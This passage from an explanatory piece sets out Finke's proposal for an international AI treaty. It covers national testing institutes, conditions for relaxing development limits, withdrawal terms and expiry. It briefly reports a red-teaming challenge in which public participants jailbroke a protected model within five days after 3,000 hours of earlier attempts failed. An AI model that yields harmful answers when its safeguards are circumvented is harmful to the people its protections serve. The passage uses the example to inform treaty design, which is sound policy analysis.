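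The weak point is that only a country's own institute may have the security clearance to test its most sensitive models. China would have to accept an American institute's word about American models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's word about Chinese ones. Either government could appoint compliant testers, and even if its institute demanded a halt, the halt would depend on the government enforcing it. International inspectors could see whether a data centre had stopped, but they couldn't easily tell whether an institute had been honest about the model.

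Finke would put limits in force first and use the evidence to lift them, so late evidence would delay the benefits of AI instead of allowing a catastrophe. A new organization would have five years to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. A party could leave the treaty on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it, such as a country outside the treaty catching up. Finke chose four months because that is about the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre.

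The conditions would have to be hard to meet without making AI safer, even for companies that tried to. Finke describes an experiment in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days. If the first result had been enough to meet a treaty's conditions, countries would have relaxed the treaty's limits too soon.

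Finke's plan would also let a government end the limits by rejecting every proposal until the treaty expires. If the parties can't agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or let it end, but an extension also needs agreement. Finke suggests that a chosen group of the parties might decide instead, which works only if the United States and China would accept being outvoted. The parties could also agree to keep the limits until they jointly decide to lift them. A government could then no longer end the limits by blocking agreement, but each would have to sign a treaty that its rival could keep in force indefinitely.
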